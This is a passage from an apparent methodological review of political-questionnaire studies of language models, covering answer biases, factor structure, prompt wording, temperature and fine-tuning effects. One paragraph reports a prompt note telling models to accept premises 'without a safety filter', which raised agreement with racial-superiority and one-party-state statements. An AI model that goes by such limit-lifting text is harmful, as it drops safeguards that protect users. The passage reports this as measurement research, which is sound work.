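| D strongly agree … A strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree |
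| Average social score | about 0 | about 0 | about -4.4 |

The preference for a position or a key cancels out because it leads the model to choose each outer option twice. The preference for disagreeing remains in full, as does acquiescence, because both depend on an option's wording and not on its position or key. Acquiescence would push the social score in the authoritarian direction. Removing either preference requires a balanced set of items, which only the economic axis has.

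*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* uses a simpler correction with two orders, "agree" first and "disagree" first. This should also cancel preferences for the first option and for the letter A, because reversing the order changes what both of them mean. The extra arrangements in the fuller correction let a researcher tell the two preferences apart.

Neither design recovers the information lost when a model answers by format instead of content. Suppose a model's political answers would put it at -6 on the economic axis, but it gives those answers only half the time and otherwise picks the first option. The first-option answers average zero over the four arrangements, so the model scores -3. In factor-analytic terms, its loadings have halved. If the model answers by format more often in a less familiar language, it will seem closer to the centre in that language even though its position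 is the same, and metric invariance will fail. For a similar reason, Debevc and colleagues caution against reading the larger models' greater distance from the origin as stronger ideological commitment, since those models may just be better at responding to the propositions.

How a study handles uncertain answers can make an even larger difference. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* averages over the two orders, keeps the modal answer to each item and submits the 62 answers to the official website. If a model puts 55 percent of its probability on the outer left-wing option of every economic item and 45 percent on the outer right-wing one, its expected economic score is about -1, but its modal answers would score about -10. Distances between expected scores are therefore not comparable to distances between modal scores, even though both procedures use the same weights.

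### Checking the direction of each answer

Because coordinates near the origin are ambiguous, Debevc and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They took the most probable option for each item and calculated the share of outer options, which shows how strong the answers are, and the share of answers pointing in an expected direction. Following earlier studies, they set this direction in advance as left on economic items and libertarian on social items. They averaged both shares over the 300 configurations mentioned earlier and three levels of numerical precision.

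Chance is 50 percent for the direction measure. On the social axis, a model that always disagreed would score 72 percent, so the researchers calculated the share separately for the 31 items and the 12 items and averaged the two, which gives any constant answer a score of 50 percent. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 without a persona. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

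| Model | Outer options (economic / social) | Expected direction, economic | Expected direction, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 79% / 78% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% / 62% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% / 48% | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% / 57% | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 58% / 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56% / 57% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% / 73% | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% / 66% | 67% | 69% |

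Gemma 3 1B lies near the origin even though it picks "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost four items in five. The direction of its answers is no better than chance, so they cancel out. Gemma 3 27B answers in the expected direction on about 70 percent of items, which is well above chance. If all items counted equally and every answer were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", answering 71 percent of items in the expected direction would give an economic score of about -4.2.

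When instructed to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B mostly expressed the same leanings more mildly. Its share of outer options fell from 61 to 21 percent on economic items and from 57 to 26 percent on social items. The share of answers in the expected direction barely changed on the social axis (71 percent) and fell only to 64 percent on the economic axis. Milder answers and guessing would both move a model's coordinates towards the origin, but the item-level answers distinguish the two.

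Repeated runs can also help rule out guessing. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 scored (-0.9, 0.3) in French, a score that random answering could produce. Across four runs, however, the variance of its scores was 0.76 on the economic axis and 0.01 on the social axis, far below the 3.91 and 1.54 expected from random answers. Its average answers to the official French items also correlated at 0.83 with its answers to a separate machine translation of the items. GPT-3.5 was evidently responding to the content, so guessing does not explain its position near the centre.

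The item-level check also raises a doubt about the social axis. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as an authoritarian leftist, the seven models above 1B parameters gave left-wing answers to 74 percent of economic items on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48 percent of social items. Refusals were very rare. In one free-text answer, Gemma 3 27B rejected the racial-superiority statement by appealing to socialist equality. An authoritarian leftist could sensibly answer this way, but the scoring rule counts the answer as libertarian. The researchers can't tell whether training or the questionnaire's coding explains the overall pattern. If the coding is at fault, the 43 social items do not all measure the same attribute in these models, and a respondent could be authoritarian about the state but still score as libertarian because of its answers on race, religion and sex.

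## What counts as a respondent, and whether model answers have a factor structure

The results for authoritarian leftists raise the question of whether the PCT's 43 social items measure a single attribute in language models. Factor analysis could help answer this, but it needs many respondents who differ on the attribute, because even a thousand people with identical politics would not show how the items are related.

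In a survey of voters, each person is one respondent, but what counts as a respondent is less obvious with language models. Researchers have used repeated runs of one model, many personas played by one model, and different models. A factor describes differences between respondents, so this choice limits what the factor can mean.

### Repeated runs of one model

Levy Yeyati and colleagues send each PCT item to the model in a separate request that contains only the instructions and that item. Earlier answers therefore can't prime later ones or lead the model to adjust them for consistency. This design is sensible for comparing languages, but it also guarantees that repeated runs with the same prompt have no common factor.

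Suppose that a model agrees with item A in 70 percent of requests and with item B in 40 percent. The requests don't affect one another, so the model agrees with both items in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 percent of runs. It agrees with B in 40 percent of the runs where it accepted A, and also in 40 percent of the runs where it rejected A. The two answers have a covariance of zero, and so does every other pair among the 62 items. In a model with one factor,

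covariance of two answers = loading of A × loading of B × variance of latent position

If every covariance is zero, then either at most one item has a loading or the latent position doesn't vary. The second explanation is more natural here because the same language model received the same prompt each time. Factor models assume that answers to different items are independent among respondents at the same position, and the answers are independent across these runs. The 400 runs therefore resemble 400 people with identical politics. A language model would show no common factor across runs whether it had firm, coherent political views or none at all.

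Real samples also contain chance correlations. Even if all 62 items were unrelated, about 95 of their 1,891 pairs would correlate significantly at the 5 percent level in a sample of 400 runs. A popular rule of thumb keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variance than a single item. The rule would keep about 30 factors from these unrelated items.

The proof fails if something that affects several items changes between runs. Suppose half the runs use an instruction under which the model agrees with A 90 percent of the time and with B 60 percent, and the other half use one under which the rates are 50 and 20 percent. The overall rates are still 70 and 40 percent, but the model now agrees with both items in 32 percent of runs, and the answers correlate at 0.18. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of PCT coordinates into variation within a prompt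 and variation between prompts, which fits this example. When every item is sent in its own request, only the variation between prompts can create a common factor, and that factor describes how the model reacts to instructions.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, could have a similar effect by moving the answers to many items away from the options the model most often chooses at once. Putting all the items in one conversation can also make answers correlated, because the model generates each answer from text that includes the earlier ones. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that this kind of consistency is a property of the conversation, not evidence of an underlying construct.

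Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tried to factor-analyse repeated runs. They gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and to each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo about 400 times. The HEXACO-60 has 60 items on six traits, including honesty-humility, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. The three OpenAI models are now outdated, but using runs as respondents poses the same problem with newer ones.

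Peereboom and colleagues could not establish the configural model that an invariance test starts from. On the dark-traits scale, GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, including "not at all like me" to all the sadistic cruelty items 401 times, which ruled out a factor analysis. The other two models' answers on that scale had too little in common to justify one. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI 0.75). Fitting it to GPT-3.5's answers produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and the estimation never converged for GPT-4.

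They also looked for a factor structure without specifying one in advance. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. Such a factor could come from a tendency to agree that varied from run to run, rather than from personality.

Peereboom and colleagues put all the items in one prompt and varied the temperature, so the answers could correlate. They found no sensible structure at fixed temperatures either. They conclude that the human traits may not exist in these models, but the experiment can't establish this. If a model is more like an individual than a population, its runs lack the variation in traits that factor analysis needs, whatever traits it may have.

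Peereboom and colleagues concede this, but reply that the dark traits should at least correlate negatively with honesty-humility, as they do in people. For GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +0.4. The reply is not convincing, because correlations across runs describe fluctuations within one model, which need not follow the pattern of differences between people, just as one person's moods over a month need not reproduce the structure of personality in a population.

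Lin warns against treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants, because this makes confidence intervals far too narrow for any claim about models in general. For example, *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) counts 105 runs from each of six models as 630 respondents.

### One model under many personas

Researchers usually create the missing variation with personas. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Without personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. Sühr and colleagues therefore told each model to answer as each of 100 fictional people, described in a few statements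 such as "I love to hike".

Even then, none of the language models showed the clean five-factor pattern found in human answers. The CFI of the full five-factor model ranged from 0.24 for GPT-3.5 to 0.58 for GPT-4. It was 0.71 for people answering a similar questionnaire, also well below the 0.95 that Sühr and colleagues treat as acceptable. A more detailed model of each trait that included a factor for acquiescence fitted human answers acceptably or nearly so, but did not converge for any of the language models. Without an acceptable baseline model, Sühr and colleagues could not run a multi-group invariance test.

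Factor models fitted GPT-4's answers better when each model covered a single trait. The average CFI was 0.74 with separate requests and 0.78 with all items in one conversation, compared with 0.79 for people. Llama 2's answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which indicates very high internal consistency, but a single-trait model of the same answers fitted poorly (CFI 0.49). Items can correlate strongly without measuring one thing, so a high alpha for the PCT's economic items wouldn't show that they have a single factor.

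The type of persona also affects the internal consistency of a model's answers. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personality-related questionnaires with 104 items in total. They used 150 generic personas, each made up of four or five random sentences, and 1,000 demographic profiles of real survey participants. With generic personas, GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 subscales. With demographic profiles, it did so on only four, and the Big Five factor model could not be estimated.

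Petrov and colleagues sent every item in a separate request at temperature zero, which removes almost all randomness. By the independence argument, the correlations between answers must therefore have come almost entirely from the persona descriptions, the only thing that requests for the same persona shared.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports an invariance test comparing simulated men with simulated women. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. By the 0.01 rule, the loadings pass but the intercepts fail. The test concerns how a language model portrays men and women. It can't show whether the scale works equally well for real men and women, or whether it works for the model when it has no persona.

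Personas make models' answers to political questionnaires vary widely. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the PCT to seven open models under 200,000 personas, most of which had no explicit political label until the researchers added one. The models' positions covered 14 to 35 percent of the chart for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 49 percent for those with 70 billion or more. Adding a right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smaller models to the right on the economic axis. The results of a factor analysis of persona answers would therefore depend partly on how well each model plays its roles.

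Language models seem to predict fairly well which political answers go together. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) analyses surveys from 155 countries and uses 75 political personas only to work out which end of each item is which. The personas' answers matched the direction of the relationship estimated from human respondents for 91 to 100 percent of the strongly related cross-national items, depending on the dimension. This agreement is impressive, but it concerns only the direction of the relationships, not their strength.

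*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares simulated respondents with Chilean participants and reports that the simulated respondents varied far less under every condition. Their left-right differences on individual proposals also did not match the direction of the human differences.

These findings make a factor in persona data hard to interpret as the model's own politics. If a well-read novelist filled in the PCT for a hundred characters, a factor analysis of the answers would probably find something like left and right. That factor would reflect the novelist's knowledge of politics and wouldn't reveal how the novelist votes. Similarly, a language model could reproduce two clear political factors across personas even if its default answers depended mostly on training to avoid controversy.

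How a model portrays political types also affects how many factors emerge. Debevc and colleagues' authoritarian-leftist persona gave authoritarian answers to fewer than half the social items. If a model can't portray people who combine left-wing economics with authoritarian social views, the economic and social axes will be more strongly correlated across its personas, and a factor analysis may merge them into one.

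Personas are still useful for checking a questionnaire's wording, because they supply the range of positions that a test for differential item functioning needs. But the result applies to GPT-5.2's default score only if the item relates to political position in the same way when the model has no persona.

### Many different models

A collection of models is the closest match to a human sample, because each model contributes its own default answers. Its main weakness is its small size. A study of 50 models is large, but the PCT has 62 items. The usual estimation method for confirmatory factor models has to invert the correlation matrix, which is impossible with fewer respondents than items. The correlations are also imprecise. With 50 models, two unrelated items would correlate beyond ±0.28 about one time in 20. Analysing only the 18 economic items would be more manageable.

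Models are also less independent of one another than survey respondents usually are. If four models from one developer share training data that leads them all to reject astrology and favour low taxes, the two items will correlate across the sample even if they don't measure a common political attribute. Counting the four models as independent evidence gives too much weight to a correlation that comes from their shared training data.

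In the broadest analysis of this kind, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires, mainly on personality, emotion and well-being, to 50 models from 16 developers, including recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They sent each item in a separate request, so any correlation between answers across the sample beyond chance reflects differences between models.

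They first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by their loadings on the questionnaire's first factor or component. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second explained 12.0 percent. The 47.1 percent is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores, and reducing each questionnaire to one score had already discarded much of the variation in individual answers.

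To find out what the component represents, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life, such as feelings and sensations, tended to correlate positively with the component (r = 0.23 between rating and correlation), while items that put the respondent in a good light tended to correlate negatively (r = -0.39). A model's position on the component therefore partly reflects how readily it claims inner experiences and how readily it gives respectable answers. This interpretation is incomplete, because the six properties the students rated together explained only 22.1 percent of the differences between items.

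Another experiment supports the part about inner experience. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models in their answers to an item fell by about 61 percent. A score that gave extra weight to the items whose variance fell most correlated at 0.86 with the component, though both are calculated from the same neutral answers.

Models from the same developer sometimes scored far apart. Scores across the models ranged from -10.3 to 8.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.4, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored -10.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13 points apart. A model's position therefore can't be predicted from its developer alone, although this doesn't make the 50 models independent.

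Noise in the models' answers also weakens correlations between items. Three items happened to appear twice in the same questionnaire with identical prompts, and the models gave the same answer both times in only 70.5 percent of cases. Averaging several answers per item would reduce this noise without requiring more models.

### Political answers from many models

A few of the 45 questionnaires cover topics close to politics. Plisiecki and colleagues analysed each one across the models that had answered all its items. The table gives the size of the first factor as its average squared loading, which would be 100 percent if the factor fully determined every answer.

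| Questionnaire | Items | Models | Factors kept | Size of first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-Wing Authoritarianism | 22 | 31 | 3 | 19.7% |
| Social Dominance Orientation | 16 | 39 | 1 | 33.8% |
| Moral Foundations | 32 | 34 | 2 | 23.5% |
| Ambivalent Sexism | 22 | 40 | 1 | 31.6% |
| Gavagai | 8 | 45 | 2 | 27.9% |

Social Dominance Orientation, which measures support for hierarchy between groups, looks the most promising. The models' answers to this scale evidently vary together, whereas in random answers from 39 models to 16 items, the largest principal component would account for only about 17 percent of the variance. Other scales did not produce the factors they were designed to measure in people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is meant to measure five foundations, but only two factors emerged, and the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory's separate hostile and benevolent scales merged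 into one. These factor counts are rough because the sample includes so few models.

The items on the Gavagai scale concern a made-up concept, and the paper that Plisiecki and colleagues cite for the scale describes it as a measure of nothing. The analysis still kept two factors. Language models can therefore differ systematically in how they answer a questionnaire that measures no construct, so finding a factor in the PCT would not by itself show that the factor was political.

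Studies of explicitly political items usually take the dimension from human answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* constructs a political space from Swiss parliamentarians' answers to 67 questions and then places the language models in it. This procedure shows where the models would fall if they were politicians, but it gives every model a position even if the models' own answers have an entirely different structure.

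*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers of 60,000 voters and 41 models to 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The first principal component of the combined answers explained 32 percent of the variance, and every model fell on the Democratic side. But fewer than one row in a thousand belonged to a model, so the component in effect describes variation among American voters.

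In another analysis, Aldahoul and colleagues compared 40 models with 16 Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases, so most of the respondents were models. They fitted a one-dimensional item response model, with Antonin Scalia fixed at the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the liberal end. This method assumes a single dimension and doesn't test for one. The language models' answers also showed little partisan pattern, as the typical model sided with the Republican and Democratic majorities about equally often.

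The models were much more consistent on the policy questions. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 for conservative or -1 for liberal and calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance averaged 0.60 for the models, about the same as for strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter (0.79). A variance of 0.60 means roughly 82 percent of a respondent's answers fall on the same side.

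This does not establish a left-right factor, which would require models that are further left on one issue to be further left on others too. If every model gave the same 37 liberal and nine conservative answers, each would look like a consistent partisan, but their answers would not vary, so there would be no correlations across models. The breakdown by issue gives some reason to doubt that such a factor exists. Of eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compare, Claude was the most conservative on abortion, Calme on policing and Gemini on climate.

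Training may also reduce the differences between models that a factor analysis needs. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, and the tuned versions were all close to strong Democrats. Adding raw models to the sample would increase the variation, but the main factor might then just separate tuned models from raw ones.

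Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, came closer to deriving a political dimension from models alone, though they didn't use a questionnaire. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model how favourable its own description was. They averaged the ratings for each of 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union. The first principal component explained 54.7 percent of the variance and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism.

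This is good evidence that models differ along a broad political dimension. However, Buyl and colleagues counted each combination of model and language as a respondent, and those prompted in Western languages tended to fall on the progressive side. Differences between languages therefore helped to create the component, so researchers can't use it to test whether English and French scores are comparable. Averaging over many figures also removes noise, so the 54.7 percent is not comparable to the size of a factor in single answers.

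We found no factor analysis of a political questionnaire's items in which all the respondents were language models, and no test of configural invariance in such a sample. We don't know whether the PCT's economic items form one factor in models, even in English.

### How much carries over from personality questionnaires

Political questionnaires may work better in language models than the failures of personality questionnaires suggest. A HEXACO item such as "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery" has no clear meaning for a system that can't visit one, whereas "The rich are too highly taxed" means the same thing whoever answers. Most political items don't ask about feelings or bodily sensations, so models' tendency to claim inner experience should matter less. So we can't assume that Plisiecki and colleagues' component accounts for close to 47 percent of the variance in political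 scores.

Acquiescence is more likely to carry over, since a model can agree too readily with statements on any subject. Sühr and colleagues compared answers to items with opposite wording, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Their measure is close to zero for the average person and 4 for a respondent who always strongly agrees. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that average answers to forward-worded and reverse-worded items correlate at +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. In humans the correlations are negative, between -0.69 and -0.82, as expected if people respond to the content.

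Agreement with items on the PCT's social axis usually counts as authoritarian, so differences in acquiescence would make the answers correlate across models and could be mistaken for a political factor. The 12 items where disagreement counts as authoritarian provide a check. Models that agree more with the other 31 items should agree less with these 12 if models differ in authoritarianism, but more if they differ only in acquiescence.

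Social desirability is harder to rule out. If models differ in how strongly their training steers them away from disreputable statements, their answers on racial superiority, punishment and obedience might vary together, with the most cautious models looking the most libertarian. Reversing the wording wouldn't help, because the respectable position would stay the same. A researcher would need items on which the authoritarian position is the respectable one.

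In the personality studies, Peereboom and colleagues and Sühr and colleagues looked for the human factor structure in language models. Comparing a model's scores in English and French raises a different question, which is whether models show the same structure in both languages (configural invariance), even if no human sample shares it. Plisiecki and colleagues provide a rough comparison of this type, between a neutral prompt and one asking models to answer in terms of their own "functional analogs" of human experience. The first component explained a similar share of the variance under both, 47.1 percent with the neutral prompt and 41.3 percent with the other. But when they applied the same item weights under both prompts, the two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.48, so individual models' positions can differ considerably even when the component is a similar size.

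If models' answers to the PCT have no common factor, the economic coordinate would be more like a price index than a test score. It would add up positions on 18 issues without a latent variable that explains why they go together. Such an index can still be informative, and Aldahoul and colleagues similarly define a model's ideology as a pattern of expressed positions that depends on the role and instructions in the prompt. But without a latent position, researchers couldn't use equal loadings and thresholds to show that a new wording or language leaves the questions unchanged, and would have to show it item by item.

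## Question wording, instructions and scale labels

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested a small change to the PCT by rewording the sentence that introduces each item. They wrote ten near-identical openings, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 at temperature zero. These two models had picked one of the four options more reliably than the others they tried.

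Mistral scored (-3.6, -5.2) when the prompt asked for its "perspective" and (-6.0, -3.5) when it asked how the model "perceives" the proposition. The economic shift of 2.4 points equals the effect of reversing about two average economic items. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) with "perceives" and (-3.2, -4.4) with "state your opinion". For both models, the two scores are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own chart for 2020. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten prompt openings.

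Rankings held up less well. With "perceives", Mistral was more libertarian than GPT-3.5 (-3.5 against -1.9). But if one team asked Mistral how it perceives the propositions and another asked GPT-3.5 for its opinion, GPT-3.5 would look more libertarian (-4.4 against -3.5). A fixed correction for each wording wouldn't solve this, because the wording must have affected the two models differently. If "perceives" moved both equally, GPT-3.5 would have scored 2.4 points further right, at +0.9, when asked for its "perspective", but it never scored on the right.

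Across the ten openings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 items and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Röttger and colleagues conclude that the instability is concentrated in a subset of items. Differential item functioning could produce this pattern, but so could a shift common to all items. Suppose a model agrees whenever its inclination to agree is above zero, and a new opening raises that inclination by 0.3 on every item. The answer to an item at -0.2 changes to agreement, while the answer to an item at -2 remains disagreement. So the 39 items on which GPT-3.5 never contradicted itself are not necessarily good anchors.

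Röttger and colleagues counted the contradictions between openings but did not sort them by direction, which would help show how an opening affects answers. If an opening makes a model readier to agree, the flips should go towards agreement. If it moves the model to the left, they should go towards the left-wing answer, whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. A mixture would suggest that the opening affects items differently.

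Negating the propositions is a more drastic rewording. In their review of earlier work, Röttger and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist when Hartmann and colleagues gave it a negated PCT. A habit of disagreeing could explain this. If a model's position on the social axis is -4 and the habit shifts its score by -1, it scores -5 on the original test. On the negated version, scored in reverse, the habit shifts the score by +1, so the model scores -3. Averaging the two scores gives the model's position of -4. But negated sentences are also harder to process, and misreading them would move the score towards the centre too.

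### A questionnaire in 300 versions

Debevc and colleagues varied eight prompt features at once, using the four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3 described earlier.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Text before the question | 6: none, or one of five notes, such as the test's official preamble |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Order of question and options | 2 |
| Format of the answer keys | 4: capital letters, small letters, numbers, or numbers starting from zero |
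| Arrangement of the options | 4 |
| Length of the persona description | 2 |
| Wording of the persona | 5 |

These features allow 134,400 combinations, or 13,440 without a persona. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which picks a small set that covers the versions of each feature evenly. Each language appears about 21 times in a set, and each instruction wording about 60 times. They drew a new set for every model, persona condition and level of numerical precision (how many bits store each of the model's parameters). They asked all 62 items under each combination, so one set required 18,600 answers.

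This design estimates each feature's average effect well, but it can't identify every interaction, such as whether one instruction works differently in Persian when the options come first.

Working from option probabilities lets the researchers divide the variance of a coordinate into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of expected scores between prompts

They call the first part response entropy, since it reflects how undecided the model is when the prompt stays the same, and the other part prompt sensitivity. For example, suppose a model always picks an outer option on an economic item, agreeing 60 percent of the time under one wording and 40 percent under another. With the average span of 1.11 points, the variance within each prompt is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.11² = 0.296. The expected scores under the two wordings differ by 0.22 points, which adds a variance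 of only 0.012.

### What a temperature of zero hides

At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), a model always gives its most probable answer. In the example, it would always agree under one wording and always disagree under the other.

| Answers | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the model's probabilities | 0.296 | 0.012 | 0.308 |
| Most probable answer only | 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

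Repeated runs of the same prompt now give the same answer, but the gap between the wordings has grown from 0.22 to 1.11 points. The model's probabilities have not changed, and its uncertainty now appears as sensitivity to wording. If the probabilities were 70 and 60 percent instead, greedy decoding would give "agree" under both wordings, and the data would not show the uncertainty.

Debevc and colleagues recalculated the scores of their four largest models for temperatures from 0 to 2. The total score stayed roughly constant, but more of it came from prompt sensitivity at low temperatures and from response entropy at high temperatures. This shift was large in the Qwen models and small in the Gemma models, whose probabilities hardly depended on temperature. Higher temperatures also blurred the differences between personas, and the researchers chose a temperature of 1 as a compromise.

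Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero in the paraphrase experiment, so some of the 23 contradictions in GPT-3.5's answers may come from items on which the model was almost evenly split. On those items, a slight change in probability would reverse the answer. Anyone who uses the model at that temperature will get these contradictions, but the wording may have changed the underlying probabilities less than they suggest.

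### Which features matter most

Debevc and colleagues measure each feature's effect as a standard deviation in compass points. Language was among the most influential features, with an effect of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and of the persona mattered more than the order of the question and options or the arrangement of the options, and numerical precision mattered least.

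In the seven models above 1B parameters, the introductory text, the instruction wording, the option arrangement and the persona wording all had statistically significant effects on both axes. The researchers point out that with 5,400 configurations per model, even small effects can be statistically significant. Gemma 3 1B was less affected, but only because its answers hardly depended on the propositions.

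The paraphrase experiment's shifts of 1.7 to 2.5 points are gaps between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten openings. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed values typically lie about three standard deviations apart, so these gaps correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points, close to the 0.5 to 0.8 points in the other study. Explicit political roles have far larger effects. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was -2.73 without a persona, -7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire.

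Most of the introductory notes had modest effects. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. In the free-text runs, however, the note telling models to accept each premise without a safety filter raised agreement by 1.32 for the racial-superiority item, 1.22 for an item on the advantages of a one-party state and 1.20 for the astrology item, on a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". The researchers highlighted these items because they changed the most, so they are not typical.

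The coordinates moved much as expected from acquiescence. If the options were evenly spaced, one extra step towards agreement on every item would raise the social score by about 3 points ((31 - 12) × 0.47 / 3) and leave the balanced economic axis unchanged. The note raised the social score by at most about 3 points and changed the economic score by between -0.01 and +0.81. It helped models follow an assigned persona in 18 of 48 comparisons and hindered them in 15. This mixed result makes sense if the note mainly encouraged agreement, since every persona has to reject some propositions.

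Differences between models can still be much larger than differences between prompts. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave three political questionnaires to 26 models with several prompt variants, and found that the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variance in scores. This supports broad contrasts between models, but it is not enough to rank models with similar scores. For example, if scores had a standard deviation of 3 points across models and 1 point across prompts, models would account for 90 percent of the variance (9 / (9 + 1)), but two models half a point apart could easily swap places if the prompts affected them differently.

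### Prompt prefixes

The studies discussed so far changed only the text around the propositions. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, also changed the propositions themselves. They used 89 propositions from the PCT and the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and had GPT-4 write two more versions of each, one reworded and one with the opposite political meaning. They combined each version with ten prefixes, including a blank one, a polite request, an appeal to the questioner's happiness and an instruction to decide whether the proposition is true. With three runs for each of 11 models, this produced 88,110 responses.

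Their measure of bias starts from the share of answers that agree with right-wing statements minus the share that disagree. They calculate the same difference for left-wing statements, then take

bias = (right-wing difference - left-wing difference) / 2

The result runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would have the same difference for both sides and score zero, however many statements each side had. The PCT's social axis does not correct for blanket agreement in this way.

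No prefix moved the chat models to the right, although GPT-3.5's score varied considerably. Prefixes could move base models, the untuned versions, to the right. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored as moderately left-wing with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing with "Please respond to the provided statement". The chat version scored as left-wing with the second prefix.

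The result for base models is less certain than it sounds. Faulborn and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the free-text answers, and discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier wasn't confident enough. They discarded many more from base models than from chat models, so the base models' scores have wide margins of error. Also, at least one of the politically opposite versions is not a simple negation of the original statement. GPT-4 turned a statement in favour of a strong leader unconstrained by parliament into one calling cooperation with parliament crucial, and a respondent could reject both without contradiction.

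### Fine-tuning and a different kind of factor analysis

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines how experimental factors, such as the prompt and the temperature, affect PCT scores. It uses analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether average scores differ between settings by more than expected from the variation within each setting. Despite its title, the paper doesn't look for latent variables, so it doesn't show whether the PCT has economic and social factors in language models.

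Kamal and colleagues gave the PCT to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the ten openings from the paraphrase experiment. The opening significantly affected the economic score in all four models. When they tested the original models alone, it affected the social score only in Gemma 3 4B. Neither temperature nor top-k, which limits the number of candidates for each next token, significantly affected average scores. The number of beams, or partial answers the model develops in parallel, affected Falcon 3's scores on both axes and, according to the detailed results, Llama 3's social score.

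Kamal and colleagues found no effect of temperature on average scores, which does not conflict with Debevc and colleagues' findings about the spread of scores. There is also some doubt about whether the temperature setting did anything. Falcon 3 and Mistral also took 8 Values, a similar political quiz, and each model's average scores were identical at the two temperatures up to rounding error. This would be very unlikely if the models had been sampling their answers at random.

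The study's more surprising result is that fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, changed the models' PCT scores about as often when the data was neutral as when it was political. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on four political datasets, such as news articles and conversations with voters, and four neutral ones, such as film reviews and mathematics problems. They counted significant changes in about 80 percent of comparisons for neutral data and 75 percent for political data. Mistral's economic score changed by 4.3 points after training on summaries of scientific papers, but only by 2.4 points after training on summaries of political news.

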